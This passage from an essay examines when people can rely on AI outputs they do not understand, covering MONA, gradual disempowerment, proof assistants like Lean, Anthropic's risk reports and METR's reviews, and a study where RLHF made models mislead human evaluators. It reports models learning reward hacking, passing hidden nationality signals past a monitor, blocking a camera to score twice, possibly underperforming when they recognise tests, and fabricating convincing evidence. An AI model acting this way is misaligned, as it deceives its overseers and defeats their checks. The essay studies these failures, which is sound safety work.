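Their remedy is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which changes what a model learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected rewards of all later steps.

A step that looks pointless can therefore earn a high score by making a trick possible later. Under MONA, the model instead learns to maximise

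r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this approval without seeing what the action leads to. A step that sets up a later trick gains nothing from the trick's success, so the model has no incentive from training to learn the sequence unless each step looks good to the overseer on its own.

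Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three small environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it got a lower measured reward but did better on unseen, high-quality tests. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, which they believe affected how it learned.

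The second experiment concerned loans. Gemini had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, which the monitor didn't catch. It summarised the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. Switching the nationalities greatly reduced its score, which showed that its decisions depended on them. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and switching the nationalities made no difference.

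In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model hid nationality anyway. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention it before training. The experiment still shows that a model can learn to pass information to itself unnoticed, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused this.

The third environment was a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then detect it and end the game. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, scoring twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

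The overseer has to base approval on their own judgement of the step, not on its results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the hidden signals returned. Relying on better forecasters carries a similar risk. Traders in a prediction market might notice the coded nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the forecast. The overseer would then approve the trick without knowing about it.

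MONA reduces performance almost by definition, because it rules out good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo would probably not have learned Move 37 this way. Each step also has to be small enough for someone to judge, and a model can still cheat within a step, for instance by writing a program that just stores the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025 and preferred better monitoring for them.

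MONA addresses plans that a model would otherwise learn through reinforcement. It doesn't help with the shop's refund problem if the three changes combined by accident. The argument was supposed to cover accidents as well as misaligned models, so someone still has to examine the combined result.

### Gradual disempowerment

The effects of accepting AI outputs can also add up across a society. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of the United States' economic output goes to pay for labour, and most governments need their citizens' taxes. If AI takes over most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI profits and would have less reason to listen to voters, as is already the case in some states that rely on oil revenue.

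Every company that replaces its accountants with a model might understand what it is buying and receive sound accounts. Kulveit and colleagues write that people could still lose their influence, even if each AI system does what its local instructions specify. Neither aligning individual systems nor carefully reviewing their outputs would therefore be enough to prevent this. The researchers suggest measuring human influence and strengthening people's control over institutions, but concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the loss of influence.

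Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds the scenario improbable because its feedback runs only one way. People organise, strike, change their minds and fight over new technology, which could slow or reverse the process. The criticism is a serious one, but it overlooks that Kulveit and colleagues consider governments restraining markets and argue that this can backfire. For example, if the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, people become dependent on the state just as it stops depending on them.

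Neither side can reliably estimate how likely the outcome is. More importantly for the argument about understanding, the harm does not have to be in any individual decision. An accountant's employer who checked the accounts for it would find nothing wrong.

### The cost of waiting for people

Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to work against careful review, because companies that keep strict human oversight will lose ground to those that hand over control. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives an idea of the cost. If review takes a fraction h of the original time and stays at human speed, while everything else becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

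1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which two are review, so h is 0.2. If a model does the other eight hours' work ten times faster, the job takes 2.8 hours and the overall gain is about 3.6 times. At a hundred times faster, the job takes just under 2.1 hours and the gain is 4.8 times. Even if the model worked instantly, the two hours of review would remain, so the job can become at most five times faster.

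By then almost all of the time is spent on review. Making the rest of the work a thousand times faster instead of a hundred would save about four minutes, whereas halving the review would save an hour, so a manager in a hurry will try to shorten the review. She could finish sooner by dividing it among five people, but each would see only a fifth of the changes, and perhaps none would see both the new refund rule and the new rule on bank accounts.

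A critic of *Cyborgism* used Amdahl's law to argue that agents would overtake systems that a person steers, and doubted that the method would speed up research by even 50%. One reply was that people should stay involved for as long as they can, since nobody knows how far human steering can go. Another participant pointed out that the law also limits damage, because if a person and a model go wrong together, they can still work only as fast as the person. This is somewhat reassuring when harm builds up slowly, but less so when a single bad approval can cause it.

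*Cyborg Periods* (2023), a post based mostly on Jan Kulveit's ideas, predicts that in many fields a person and an AI together will outperform either alone only for a time, after which the person will add almost nothing or make the result worse. It gives chess as an example. One commenter objected that a human partner can always play the engine's move, so can't weaken the team. But a partner who always plays the engine's move isn't checking anything, and overruling the engine will usually be a mistake.

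A company in such a field would keep the person only for safety, and its work would be slower as a result. The limit of five times assumes that review still takes two hours. It would rise if the reviewer could confirm that a result is correct without understanding it first.

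## When an output can be relied on without being understood

A reviewer can sometimes confirm a result she doesn't understand. Suppose she asks a model for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, and it answers 83 and 97. She multiplies them and gets 8,051. She doesn't need to know how the model found the numbers, what it was trained to do, or how much better it is at arithmetic than she is, because a wrong pair would have failed the check.

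*Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives the example of multiplying two prime numbers of a thousand digits each. Recovering the primes from their product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Internet security depends on this difference.

Now suppose the model proposes a research plan for making AI models honest. Developers would reward a model for true answers to thousands of questions, then test it on new questions whose answers people also know. The plan looks sensible and the first results are good, but a model that had learned to say whatever people will believe would also pass the test, because people believe the truth about these questions. The flaw would show only on questions that nobody can check, perhaps years later, when people had come to depend on the answers.

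### Whether checking is easier than producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, gave as one reason that evaluation is easier than generation. He called this "a very general principle" that also holds for alignment research. His strategy depended on it, because he wanted to build an AI that could make more progress on alignment than people can, and people would have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

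Some of Leike's evidence comes from programming. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, he said that it is easier to confirm a bug someone has pointed out than to find one. He stated the principle more cautiously in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, saying that it held "for a lot of tasks that we care about", among which he still included alignment research.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks that checking is often hard, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he traces most of his disagreement with the researcher Paul Christiano to this point. If checking is generally easy, Wentworth writes, then delegation is fundamentally viable, and a person can hand over almost any task and reject bad work. He tests this idea against ordinary goods in his house. A buyer can find an office chair comfortable in the shop and learn only a year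 later that it hurts her back.

The idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one owes a lot to computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and it includes factoring and sudoku. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, which is the conjecture P ≠ NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so we can't use the conjecture to work out how many of the tasks people give to models meet that condition.

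Someone who shares Leike's view can reply that the person doesn't have to accept work that is hard to check. If the programmer asks for a billing fix and gets three hundred ingenious lines, she can ask for something plainer. This is a good reply when a plainer solution exists, but it doesn't help with the plan for honest models, because any version that tests the model only on questions people can answer has the same flaw.

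It also matters which property the person checks. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly verify that it works. This is true of what a visitor can see, but a specialist might need weeks to determine whether the site leaks passwords.

Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation is about one person's ability at both tasks, but oversight requires a person to evaluate what a model generates. Suppose a chemist can devise syntheses up to difficulty 5 on some scale and judge them up to difficulty 7. Evaluation is easier for her than generation, but she still can't judge the syntheses of a model that works at difficulty 9.

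Which side is right depends on the task. The factors of 8,051 are safe to accept because one quick check covers everything the reviewer asked for. Alignment research seems closer to Wentworth's chair, at least when the claim is about how future models will behave.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

To check a mathematical proof, a referee traditionally had to understand it. A proof assistant is a program that can check one without a referee, provided that someone writes it in a formal language. The official introduction to Lean, the proof assistant behind most of the recent results, explains that every step must appeal to earlier definitions and theorems, all the way down to basic axioms and rules. In practice, the process goes like this:

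1. A person or a model writes the definitions, such as what a group is.
2. They use those definitions to state the theorem.
3. They write a proof, which may run to millions of lines.
4. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps. Its kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the rules, and a single bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.
5. Someone confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms and never the keyword "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a gap.
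6. Someone runs the proof through other kernels, written independently, in case the first one has a bug.

Lean's Comparator tool handles much of the last two steps. It compares the finished proof with a statement and a list of axioms that people set in advance, so a model can't pass by proving something easier.

If a proof passes Lean's checker, the theorem follows from the axioms, whether the proof came from a Fields medallist or from a model with bad intentions. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, which would take about 200 days to read at one line a second without sleeping.

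Checking an output can require a larger computer than the reviewer has. Before Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the mathematician who writes the blog Xena to look at the 13 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the mathematician's own computer ran out of memory. The mathematician refused to vouch for the proof until it compiled on a 96-core machine that Anthropic lent.

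The kernel can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Both Lean and nanoda, an independent kernel, accepted it. Lean's creator explains why in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Lean's kernel skipped a check on one kind of argument, and a week-old version of nanoda had a different bug that let the same argument through. The developers wrote a fix for Lean within an hour of the report.

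Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on proof assistants for decades, took this as evidence against relying on a second checker. He writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he doesn't know of any case where an independent checker caught an error the main kernel had missed. De Moura answers that the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs at once. The nanoda bug had already been fixed, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof.

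Lean has since become less likely to accept a false proof. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote under close supervision, together with a proof that con-leche never accepts a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. A fault in the compiler or in the software that runs con-leche could still let a false proof through, so Lean also comes with a version in another programming language, which is unlikely to share the fault. Joachim Breitner, who supervised Claude's work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people used con-leche when they rushed to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

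Anyone who relies on a Lean proof is therefore still trusting software. But that software is a few small programs that experts have examined closely, and the same programs check every proof. Trusting them is much better than trusting the model that wrote the 17.4 million lines.

### The definitions and the statement

No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches what people meant by it. Xena gives two lines of Lean that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive integers and n is at least 3. The lines compile, but the statement is false because it lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. In Lean these include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

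People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone defined "simple group" so strictly that no group qualified, any claim about all simple groups would be true, and a model could prove it in a few lines. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless.

The classification of finite simple groups shows how much checking a proof can require. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Simple groups are the ones that can't be broken down into smaller groups. The classification sorts all the finite ones into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. Its proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by about a hundred mathematicians.

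Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. Nobody needs to read most of those lines. According to Xena, the definitions that give the theorem its meaning take up about 5,600 lines. At a hundred lines an hour, a mathematician could read the definitions in about 56 hours, but would need more than two hundred working years to read the full proof.

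Yet Xena says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Xena suggests that the strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's agents proved the theorem. If they had defined one sporadic group wrongly, the real one would probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But this argument doesn't rule out a definition that is too loose. If one entry on the list let in groups that don't belong there, the theorem would be weaker than the real classification and still provable, so someone should spend the 56 hours checking the definitions.

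The work also showed that human readers had missed errors. Axiom found many slips in the published arguments and 34 deviations it considered noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) says that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. Experts had relied on that proof for years. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) proves the theorem another way. For this kind of work, a mechanical check of every step is a stronger safeguard than a person who has read the proof and believes she understands it.

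A reader can also go wrong by assuming that a paper and its Lean file prove the same theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Xena found that, of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an open question since 1960, but its Lean file proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could have assumed that the code proved the conjecture.

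Even when the statements match, the written argument may differ from the one Lean checked. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up, and found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. They also proved that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that the problem is harder than deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This result concerns all possible texts, so a mathematician may still be able to confirm one particular translation. But someone who wants to know why a theorem is true can't assume that the written proof gives a correct reason.

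An error in a definition can spread to the proofs that use that definition. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other mathematicians support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into formal language, but warn that a careless effort would be more likely to do "lasting damage" than merely waste resources.

### What understanding the proof adds

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2009, concerns what quantum computers can do with random data. It applies to polynomials of degree d in n yes-or-no variables whose values lie between 0 and 1 and vary by more than some fixed amount. According to the conjecture, at least one variable in any such polynomial has an influence of at least 1/poly(d), so flipping it makes a noticeable difference however large n is.

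If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. An ordinary computer can therefore read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on, until it can estimate the quantum computer's answer on most inputs. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

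*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026, on the third day of a run with a non-public Anthropic model. Lean accepted the proof, and human experts then read and understood it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) recalls writing in 2019 about an earlier attempt that turned out to be wrong, so people working without a formal check had already made mistakes on this problem.

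Aaronson also explains that the theorem rules out a kind of speed-up that most researchers had not expected anyway, and that it doesn't undermine quantum computing or change how anyone should build a quantum computer. He could say this because he and Andris Ambainis had worked out the conjecture's consequences in 2009, long before anyone could prove it. To use the theorem correctly, a person has to understand its statement but not its proof.

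The experts who studied the proof learned to reconstruct it, which includes knowing which assumptions it needs and whether its ideas apply elsewhere. Mathematicians could not yet do this for most of OpenAI's October results. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The proof had a Lean certificate, but Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that apparently no human had understood it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the problem for most of her career and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Other researchers could already cite the theorem safely, but they were not well placed to extend the proof.

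A correct theorem can still leave a practical question open. Suppose a bank protects its data with lattice cryptography, which relies on the difficulty of problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. A model then proves, and Lean confirms, that a quantum computer can solve some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,000, for example, n^(log₂ n) is about 2⁹⁹, while 2ⁿ is 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

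The bank's managers want to know whether they have to replace its systems. They can't tell from the theorem alone, because it applies only to certain lattices and describes how the number of steps in the attack grows with the size of the problem. They would need cryptographers to find out whether the bank's systems use such lattices, how many steps the attack would take at the sizes they use, and whether the attack is likely to improve.

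The cryptographers wouldn't have to recheck the proof line by line, but they would have to understand exactly what the theorem covers. The managers would rely on the cryptographers.

### Proofs and tests for software

The programmer at the shop could in principle ask for a proof that her billing database never accepts two charges with the same key. The model's scheme would satisfy this, and a proof assistant could confirm it. But the server could still store a key, crash and never send the charge. To exclude that fault, she would have to specify that every customer pays exactly once and include crashes in the formal description of the server, and by then she would have found the flaw herself.

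For many programs, writing a complete specification takes about as much work as writing the program. For other tasks, such as recognising a tumour in a scan, nobody knows how to write one. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research group FAR.AI, treats verification as an important part of AI safety but warns against claiming too much for it. One reason it gives is that conventional software, the kind people can verify, won't outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best.

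Most programmers therefore rely on tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Unlike a proof, which covers every case within its statement, tests cover only the cases someone thought to include. Suppose the programmer tests the date fix with a customer who signs up on 31 January and should next be billed on 28 February. The version that counts from the previous bill would pass this test, and she would find its error only by testing the March bill too.

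She can write that test because she knows how the mistake works. The double charges happen only when two requests arrive at once, so a test that sends one request at a time would never reproduce them. For the encryption code, an obvious test is to encrypt a card number, decrypt it and check that the same number comes back. A program that encrypted by adding 1 to every digit and decrypted by subtracting it would pass, but a thief could work out the card numbers in seconds.

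Tests are good evidence that a program works when the person choosing them knows how it could fail. Choosing them well therefore requires some of the understanding that testing is supposed to replace. Tests lose much of their value when the model writes both the program and the tests, because an oversight in one is likely to recur in the other.

### A record of past success

When the programmer approves the encryption code, she also relies on how well the model has done before. People trust a good accountant or a brand of lift in the same way, and this is sensible for routine work. If she has checked a hundred of the model's date fixes and found them sound, she has reason to expect that the next one will be too, though a few cases would give only a rough estimate of its reliability.

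The record is much less useful to her once the task changes, because her hundred examples were all about dates and none were about encryption. Developers also replace models every few months, and a new version can do better on average while making mistakes that the old one never made.

Lean went through something similar. Breitner writes that running several checkers served well for many years and that people found very few serious bugs. In 2026, AI models became good at finding such bugs and began writing much larger proofs. Lean's good record came from a time when hardly anyone was searching for its kernel's weaknesses so effectively, though the kernel itself was no worse than before. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to.

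A record also includes only the failures that someone noticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's safety assessment, says that for eleven months Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for misuse. The filters seemed to be working until Anthropic found the gap, and it then revised an earlier rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons. A flaw in the shop's encryption could go unnoticed until someone steals the card numbers, and the programmer would meanwhile count the code as one of the model's successes.

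### Relying on a model's limits

People can also rely on a model without understanding a particular output if the model isn't able to do much harm. AI companies use this argument for the safety of their own systems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that misalignment in the company's models is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, first because the models probably lack the strong covert capabilities they would need to do serious damage unnoticed. It also cites the track record of earlier Anthropic models and safeguards such as monitoring.

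In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tended to agree that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

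Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the researchers say they didn't change any of their conclusions.

Relying on limited capability is risky because developers are working to remove the limits. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. An assessment that was right about July's models may be wrong about the next ones, even if neither their alignment nor the company's monitoring gets worse. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

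The limits also become harder to demonstrate. A test shows that a model can't do something only if the model fails it. Once models pass nearly every item, the test no longer indicates how much more they could do. This had already happened with the tests of whether Claude could automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February report, found that Anthropic's judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The reviewers did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

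By November, METR had seen far more of the company's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic also lists among its report's limitations that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose, so a poor result is weaker evidence of inability in a more capable model.

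If Anthropic can no longer argue that its models are too weak to do serious harm, it will have to show that they are aligned or that its monitoring would catch harmful behavior. METR found those parts of the case less convincing. The programmer also relies on the model's weakness, on a smaller scale, when she assumes that it isn't good enough to write a flaw she would overlook.

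## When wrong outputs become convincing

A faulty change harms the shop only if the model writes it and the programmer then accepts it. The share of all outputs that are wrong and still get accepted is

accepted errors = e × m,

where e is the model's error rate and m is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that the overseer accepts as correct.

Suppose the model gets 10% of its changes wrong and the programmer catches 80% of those errors. She misses the other 20%, so 2% of all changes are accepted errors. The shop then moves to a newer model that gets only 2% of its changes wrong, but she catches just 20% of those errors, so accepted errors are 1.6% of all changes (0.02 × 0.8). Nearly as many errors reach the customers, even though the new model makes one-fifth as many.

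Her catch rate can fall that far without her getting any worse at checking. Suppose that in a thousand changes the old model made 80 obvious mistakes, which she always spots, and 20 hidden ones, which she never spots. The new model makes 4 obvious mistakes and 16 hidden ones. She still catches every obvious mistake, but those are now only a fifth of the total. The improvement looks enormous to her because she used to send back 80 changes and now sends back 4, and she can't count the mistakes she missed.

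This kind of decline is no reason to go back to the old model. Even if she stopped checking the new one altogether, 2% of changes would be accepted errors, the same as before. It would be worse if a model made as many mistakes as the old one but more of them were hidden. If 60 of the old model's 100 mistakes had been hidden, 6% of changes would have been accepted errors, and its benchmark scores would have been the same. Some researchers think training on human ratings can have this effect.

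### Three kinds of reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards:

- The correctness reward is what the developer really wants, such as a program that works. Establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
- The human reward is the rating that one person gives, typically under time pressure.
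- The training reward is a cheap automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model.

Training directly raises only the training reward, and a model can often raise it in ways that fool nobody. For example, researchers once rewarded a model for summaries that scored well on an automatic measure, and it learned to write barely readable ones that any reader could reject. Wen and colleagues worry about reward models that have learned people's weaknesses from their ratings. If raters tend to believe confident arguments, the reward model will score such arguments highly, and the model trained with it will learn to fool people too.

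A little algebra shows how close this is to the number that matters to the user. If a is the share of correct outputs that people accept, then the share of all outputs they accept is

approval = (1 − e) × a + e × m.

The last term represents accepted errors. A developer who trains for approval hopes e will fall, but approval also rises if m rises, and the developer can't tell from the ratings which change caused the increase.

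The incentive to be right also weakens as wrong outputs become more convincing. Suppose people accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Correcting a wrong answer then raises its chance of approval by 60 percentage points. If they accept 70% of wrong answers, correcting one adds only 20 points.

### The experiment with human evaluators

Earlier studies showed that models can mislead people when researchers instruct or train them to. Wen and colleagues tested whether this also happens when nobody intends it. They trained two small models with RLHF, one to answer questions and one to write programs, and had people judge outputs from before and after the training.

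The questions were about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). Each question had two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it, and an evaluator had three minutes to decide which was correct. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage, but at an ordinary reading speed they could read only about a fifth of it in that time.

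For the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run the program and write their own tests. The benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem, determined whether the program was actually correct.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was specific to the task and imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments. The other was general and came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the outputs of two models. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. People in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the benchmark's two easiest tests. This crude rule correlated with an evaluator's judgement almost as well as another evaluator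 did (0.59, compared with 0.63).

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but people approved more of them and judged them less accurately.

| Training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
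| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, people choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. This rules out the harmless explanation that a better model stops making the obvious mistakes. The evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, and no evaluator saw the same question twice. They also didn't put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the questions for both versions, and on the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The share of evaluators who got worse was 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general one and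 90% in programming, although with only ten programmers that last result is barely significant (p = 0.049).

The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. Whether reinforcement learning makes errors persuasive therefore depends on what the reward measures.

### What made the errors hard to see

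The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the invented evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. Afterwards it was convincing. For a question about open-access journals, the RLHF-trained model supported a wrong answer with what looked like quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. Before RLHF, the model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other, which made the faulty reasoning easy to notice. After RLHF, the arguments stayed consistent, and any faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

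Before RLHF, the model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, its wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen. In one example, the model's program after RLHF passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for its program for the same problem before RLHF, but the evaluator accepted only the program written after RLHF.

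The code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled loops. An evaluator who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests, and the training had made the programs good at passing simple tests. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Someone who checks code by looking for familiar mistakes would take their absence as a good sign.

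*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) describes something similar without any change in training. In three rounds of judging chatbot answers, evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser, and let well-formed wrong answers pass. They also tended to confuse criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. The researchers deliberately changed both the tasks and the rating forms between rounds, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

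Errors that people can't see may also be hard to detect from a model's internal activity. An earlier probe, a small classifier that reads this activity, was almost perfect at catching bad code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it. But when Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model, it did little better than guessing. They concluded that a detector built for deliberate deception may miss errors that have become convincing by accident.

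### Problems in the training setup

Three other researchers wanted to build on this experiment, so they ran its code. Their models soon began choosing either answer A or answer B about 98% of the time, whatever the question. The researchers looked for the cause and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025).

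During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, and in about 86–88% of cases it judged that they did not. The reward model received none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

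A model in that position can't learn to be right, because it usually doesn't have the information and the reward model wouldn't recognise a correct answer anyway. It can only learn to sound more convincing. The original paper presented its setup as standard RLHF and mentioned neither restriction.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which could read longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

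They also tried the new model and new instructions with the restrictions put back. In the original experiment, they had recognised reward hacking by accuracy falling while the reward rose. This time accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but didn't fall as the reward rose. That result is hard to reconcile with their summary, which attributes the hacking entirely to the missing stories. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to stop it, and they didn't test which. They did show that the original result is fragile, since fairly ordinary changes made it disappear.

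Their evidence has gaps as well. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would have found the corrected model's wrong answers. They retrained in only one of the three settings, partly because each run needed eight expensive processors for about three days. For the task-specific reward, they note that the reward model had the same blind spot, but they ran no experiment.

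They made only small checks in programming. The code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense code. They would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on the programming evaluators.

The original team answered that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, meant to imitate flawed supervision. They said they had never prompted the model to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception. They argued that withholding the article from the reward model represents real raters, who often lack the time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They stood by the word "unintended" but accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

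The point about raters is partly fair, since their own evaluators couldn't read a whole passage in three minutes. But a person can at least look up a quotation in that time, which the reward model couldn't do. Whether or not anyone meant the model to deceive, readers of the original paper could not have known that the model seldom had enough of the story to answer honestly.

### How much of the finding survives

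People judged outputs without knowing which version of the model had written them, and they accepted many more wrong outputs from the trained version. Nobody has disputed these human data. So a model's errors can become more convincing while its accuracy stays the same, and people who try just as hard may not notice.

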